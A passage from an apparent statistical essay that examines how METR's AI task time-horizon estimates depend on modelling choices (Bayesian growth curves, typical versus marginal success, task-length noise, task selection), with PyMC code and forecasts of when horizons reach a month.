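METR effectively removed the penalty by setting C to 100,000. Barry also tried pulling each system's slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. Predictions for held-out task families kept improving as the pull got stronger, and the best version gave every system the same slope, which corresponds to a between-system standard deviation of zero for the slopes in a hierarchical model. Regularizing the slopes was reasonable, but METR's penalty pulled them towards zero, which was the wrong value.

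### Four growth curves in Stan

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's separate curves with a single Bayesian model in Stan. It takes the two-parameter item response model and adds one equation for each task's difficulty, b_t, and one for each system's ability, θ_i:

b_t ~ Normal(α + γ × log length_t, σ)

θ_i ~ Normal(f(release date_i), σ_ability)

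A task's difficulty b_t depends on its length, but with large random scatter. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as an ordinary task 4.7 times as long, and at two standard deviations the factor is about 22.

The function f describes how ability grows over time. Moss tried four shapes. A straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially, and the posterior median for its doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). A quadratic and a power law both allowed faster growth, and a saturating curve levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, with leave-one-out scores at most about 6 points apart, but they gave very different forecasts for the 50% horizon:

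| Growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

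Each interval is calculated as if its curve had the right shape. An analyst who reported only the linear row would give a 95% interval just over two years wide for the date of the 125-year horizon, and that interval would exclude the quadratic model's average date. The leave-one-out scores can't show which curve is right, because they measure how well a model predicts one missing result among systems already released. Fitting the models to older systems and predicting newer ones would be a more relevant test.

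Moss also tried a fifth shape, in which ability becomes infinite on some date (a "singularity"). The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior. Stan would still have printed a mean and a 95% interval for the date, and someone who saw only those numbers might have mistaken them for a finding.

Moss let AI coding assistants choose the priors and judged the results reasonable, but didn't check how sensitive the forecasts were to the priors. The post justifies this by saying there is plenty of data. That is true for task difficulty, which is estimated from thousands of attempts. But the growth curve has only one ability estimate per AI system, and there are about two dozen systems at most. The prior is most likely to matter for this curve, which produces the forecasts.

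Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a linear trend or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves to all the available data and found that their scores still differed by at most about 3 points. Adding the older systems revealed a bend that no single smooth curve captured well. Korenblit, a data science student who extended Moss's model, put the bend in early 2024, with a slope more than seven times steeper afterwards. Stacking, which finds the mixture of models that predicts best, gave 64% of the weight to the bent line and the rest to a straight one, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

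### Typical and marginal success

Moss claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. This claim depends on what 80% success means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of passing an average one-hour task, and that a third of one-hour tasks are average, a third are two logits easier and a third are two logits harder. The system's chances on the three groups are then 80%, 97% and 35%, which average 71%. Its typical success rate at one hour is 80%, but its marginal success rate, the chance of passing a randomly chosen one-hour task, is 71%. As with a domain's median task and its expected score, averaging pulls the result towards one half. The system reaches a marginal rate of 80% only on shorter tasks. When the typical rate is 50%, the marginal rate is also 50%, because the three chances are 50%, 88% and 12%.

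The marginal rate is more useful to an evaluator, who usually doesn't know whether the next task will be hard. Moss argued that METR reported something close to the typical horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for the marginal rate.

Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method is closer to marginal. METR fits its curve to the results of every task of a given length, easy and hard together. In the one-hour example, the pass rate would be 71%, and the fitted curve would pass near that value. The variation in difficulty makes the fitted slope shallower, although the equation has no term for it. For the newest system, which he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa also compared Moss's typical horizon of 110 minutes with METR's horizon of 42 minutes and Moss's marginal horizon of 5 minutes.

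Moss conceded that METR's figure isn't typical, but still thought it wasn't marginal either, because METR doesn't average over a distribution of difficulty. That averaging is necessary only if the model separates difficulty from length. A simple average of pass rates over all one-hour tasks already estimates the marginal rate.

One of the alternatives to the logistic curve in Barry's later note amounts to a direct test. It is a local regression, which roughly averages the pass rates of tasks of similar length and doesn't assume any overall shape. The published adjustments imply that this method gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 for METR's curve. So METR's 80% horizon appears to be nearly marginal, and the tenfold overstatement probably comes from Moss's model. That model assumes the same normal scatter at every task length, which may have made short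 tasks look riskier than they are.

Barry had also built an unpublished Bayesian version of the time-horizon model, using the earlier task suite. Its marginal 80% horizons for leading systems were about twice METR's, though most were still within the uncertainty. Its 50% horizons were often higher too, partly because Barry defined the horizon using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Moss used all the tasks, so errors in the experts' estimates of task length counted as variation in difficulty.

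That explains only part of the gap. Moss's scatter has a variance of about 2.4 on the log scale. By Barry's later figures, timing errors would contribute about 1.1 of that (nearly half) for tasks with only an estimated length, and about 0.3 (an eighth) for tasks that two people had completed.

The disagreement matters less for forecasts than for estimates of current capability. The 22-fold gap between 5 minutes and 110 minutes is about four and a half doublings, or about 19 months at 4.3 months per doubling. Moss's linear forecast for a one-month horizon at 80% success shifts by about the same amount, from February 2029 for typical tasks to October 2030 for the marginal rate.

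### Alternative curves for one system

Barry tested how much other reasonable choices would change METR's results, mostly using Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. In one experiment, he changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a pass. Although this could only raise Opus 4.6's scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If it predicts a 99.9% chance of success, a single failure reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with only 0.7 if it predicts 50%. AI systems occasionally fail trivial tasks, and these failures make the curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When all the short tasks were counted as passes, the curve could be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

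Barry tested, among other alternatives, a 99.5% ceiling on the predicted success rate, a Beta-binomial likelihood, curves with thicker tails and several methods that don't assume a curve shape. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Nearly all the results fell within METR's wide confidence intervals.

He was least sure about errors in the task lengths. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. In a list this noisy, the longest task lengths are probably overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. This makes the strongest systems' 50% horizons too long.

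To estimate the size of the effect, Barry used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). He added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The unadjusted figures, apart from the 12 hours, are calculated from his percentage changes.

| Curve | 50% horizon | Adjusted for noise | 80% horizon | Adjusted for noise |
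|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, METR's version | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, same slope for all systems | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

The adjustment brings the 50% horizons much closer together. The shared-slope curve, which predicted held-out families best, changes the least. But the extrapolation is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

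A Bayesian model can treat the true task lengths as unknowns instead. Here is one way to write it in PyMC, with one row of data for each pair of system and task:

```python
import pymc as pm

with pm.Model():
    # True task lengths, in log minutes
    mean_len = pm.Normal("mean_len", mu=2, sigma=2)
    sd_len = pm.HalfNormal("sd_len", sigma=4)
    log_t = pm.Normal("log_t", mu=mean_len, sigma=sd_len, shape=n_tasks)
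    pm.Normal("recorded", mu=log_t, sigma=timing_error,
              observed=recorded_log_length)

    # Difficulty varies among tasks of the same true length
    sd_diff = pm.HalfNormal("sd_diff", sigma=1)
    z = pm.Normal("z", mu=0, sigma=1, shape=n_tasks)
    difficulty = log_t + sd_diff * z

    # Horizons for each system, one shared slope
    log_h = pm.Normal("log_h", mu=4, sigma=3, shape=n_systems)
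    slope = pm.LogNormal("slope", mu=0, sigma=0.5)
    p = pm.math.invlogit(slope * (log_h[system] - difficulty[task]))

    kappa = pm.LogNormal("kappa", mu=1, sigma=1)
    pm.BetaBinomial("passes", n=attempts, alpha=kappa * p,
                    beta=kappa * (1 - p), observed=passes)
    draws = pm.sample()
```

The analyst supplies `timing_error`. From Barry's estimates, it would be 1.05 for an expert's guess and 0.78/√n for a task that n people completed. These values matter because, if AI systems keep failing a task recorded as one hour long, the task may take people four hours, or it may take one hour and be unusually hard for AI. The AI results fit either explanation, because they depend only on the total difficulty. Repeated human timings can separate the two, but many of the longest tasks have none. In the discussion of Moss's post, Barry estimated that only about 5 of the 30 longest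 tasks had a human time at all.

Korenblit extended Moss's model with a similar layer for timing errors and tried two priors for the error in the experts' estimates, 0.8 and about 1.25 on the log scale. The results didn't change much.

### Which tasks are in the suite

Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions. About 15% of the tasks are public. Excluding them changed most systems' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

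Most of that drop came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of AI research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The problems involve optimization, which Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at, so Barry suspects that the gain was real and shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

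The earlier suite had even fewer tasks in the range that mattered most. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the suite's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading systems' horizons fell in 2025.

The bootstrap accounts for some of this because it resamples families and tasks, but it can't create kinds of task that METR never included, or tasks longer than 30 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

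Suppose a developer had set a capability threshold at a 50% horizon of 8 hours, about one working day. The next table gives the probability that Opus 4.6 exceeds it under four of the analyses above. The calculation uses a normal distribution for the log of the horizon, with a 95% interval from half to twice each estimate, which is probably too narrow for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Probability of exceeding 8 hours |
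|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 87% |
| Same slope for all systems | 8.4 hours | 55% |
| METR's curve, adjusted for noisy lengths | 7.6 hours | 45% |
| METR's curve, private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 38% |

At a cut-off of 0.5, two of the analyses would justify acting and the other two wouldn't. At 0.10, all four would.

### A bend between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and log task length with a flexible curve shared by all the systems, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range the relationship is close to a straight line. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it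 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their fuller model is an item response model with effects for tasks and families and a Beta-binomial likelihood. They use the Beta-binomial because a system's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Like Moss, they average over task difficulty to get the marginal success rate, but they let the scatter vary with task length.

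On held-out task families, their two models both did better than the shared-slope logistic model on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

The fuller model could easily be written in Stan or PyMC, but Nguyen and Fithian fitted it by maximum likelihood, without priors on its top-level parameters. Their improvement came from the model's structure. They also found that the systems' estimated abilities, once rescaled, were almost identical to the log horizons from the straight-line model. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its conversion into human minutes is inaccurate.

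### Working out human times from AI results

Human timings are expensive, so in *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid most of them. They fitted a two-parameter item response model with hierarchical priors to AI results from several benchmarks, then used 170 METR tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into human time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, and the linear fit explained 81% of the variation in log time.

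The fit is looser than it sounds because the task lengths range from about a second to many hours. If they are spread evenly on a log scale, the remaining 19% means a typical error of about a factor of 4 for a single task, which is close to the scatter in Moss's model.

The conversion did better on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The predicted time was within a factor of 2 of the fastest human solution for 92% of the challenges, though Liu and colleagues left out any that no AI system had solved. They also estimated that the leading systems' 50% horizon doubles about every six months. They describe this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because the conversion into hours is based on METR's own timings.

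### The November 2026 update

Barry now leads capabilities tracking at the research group Epoch AI, and his published Bayesian model is for a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Álvarez and Barry (2026) adopted the model in November 2026, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, because they wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI systems. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) pointed out a weakness in a post, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The logit of a perfect score is infinite, so an analyst using logits of benchmark scores has to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. The choice between 99% and 99.9% can matter for the same reason that the prior matters after ten passes in ten.

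METR updated its measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are much longer and more open-ended tasks. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, so timing errors could matter more than before. The results also depended heavily on the kind of task. When AI systems had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

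Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading systems, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures allow a rough check of Moss's forecasts. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the horizon would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in spring 2027 and a full calendar month (730 hours) around the end of 2027. Both dates fall within the quadratic model's interval but before the linear model's 95% interval, which begins in March 2028. This favours faster-than-exponential growth, but only weakly, because the new suite contains different tasks and the projection follows the strongest systems, while Moss fitted the trend to all systems.
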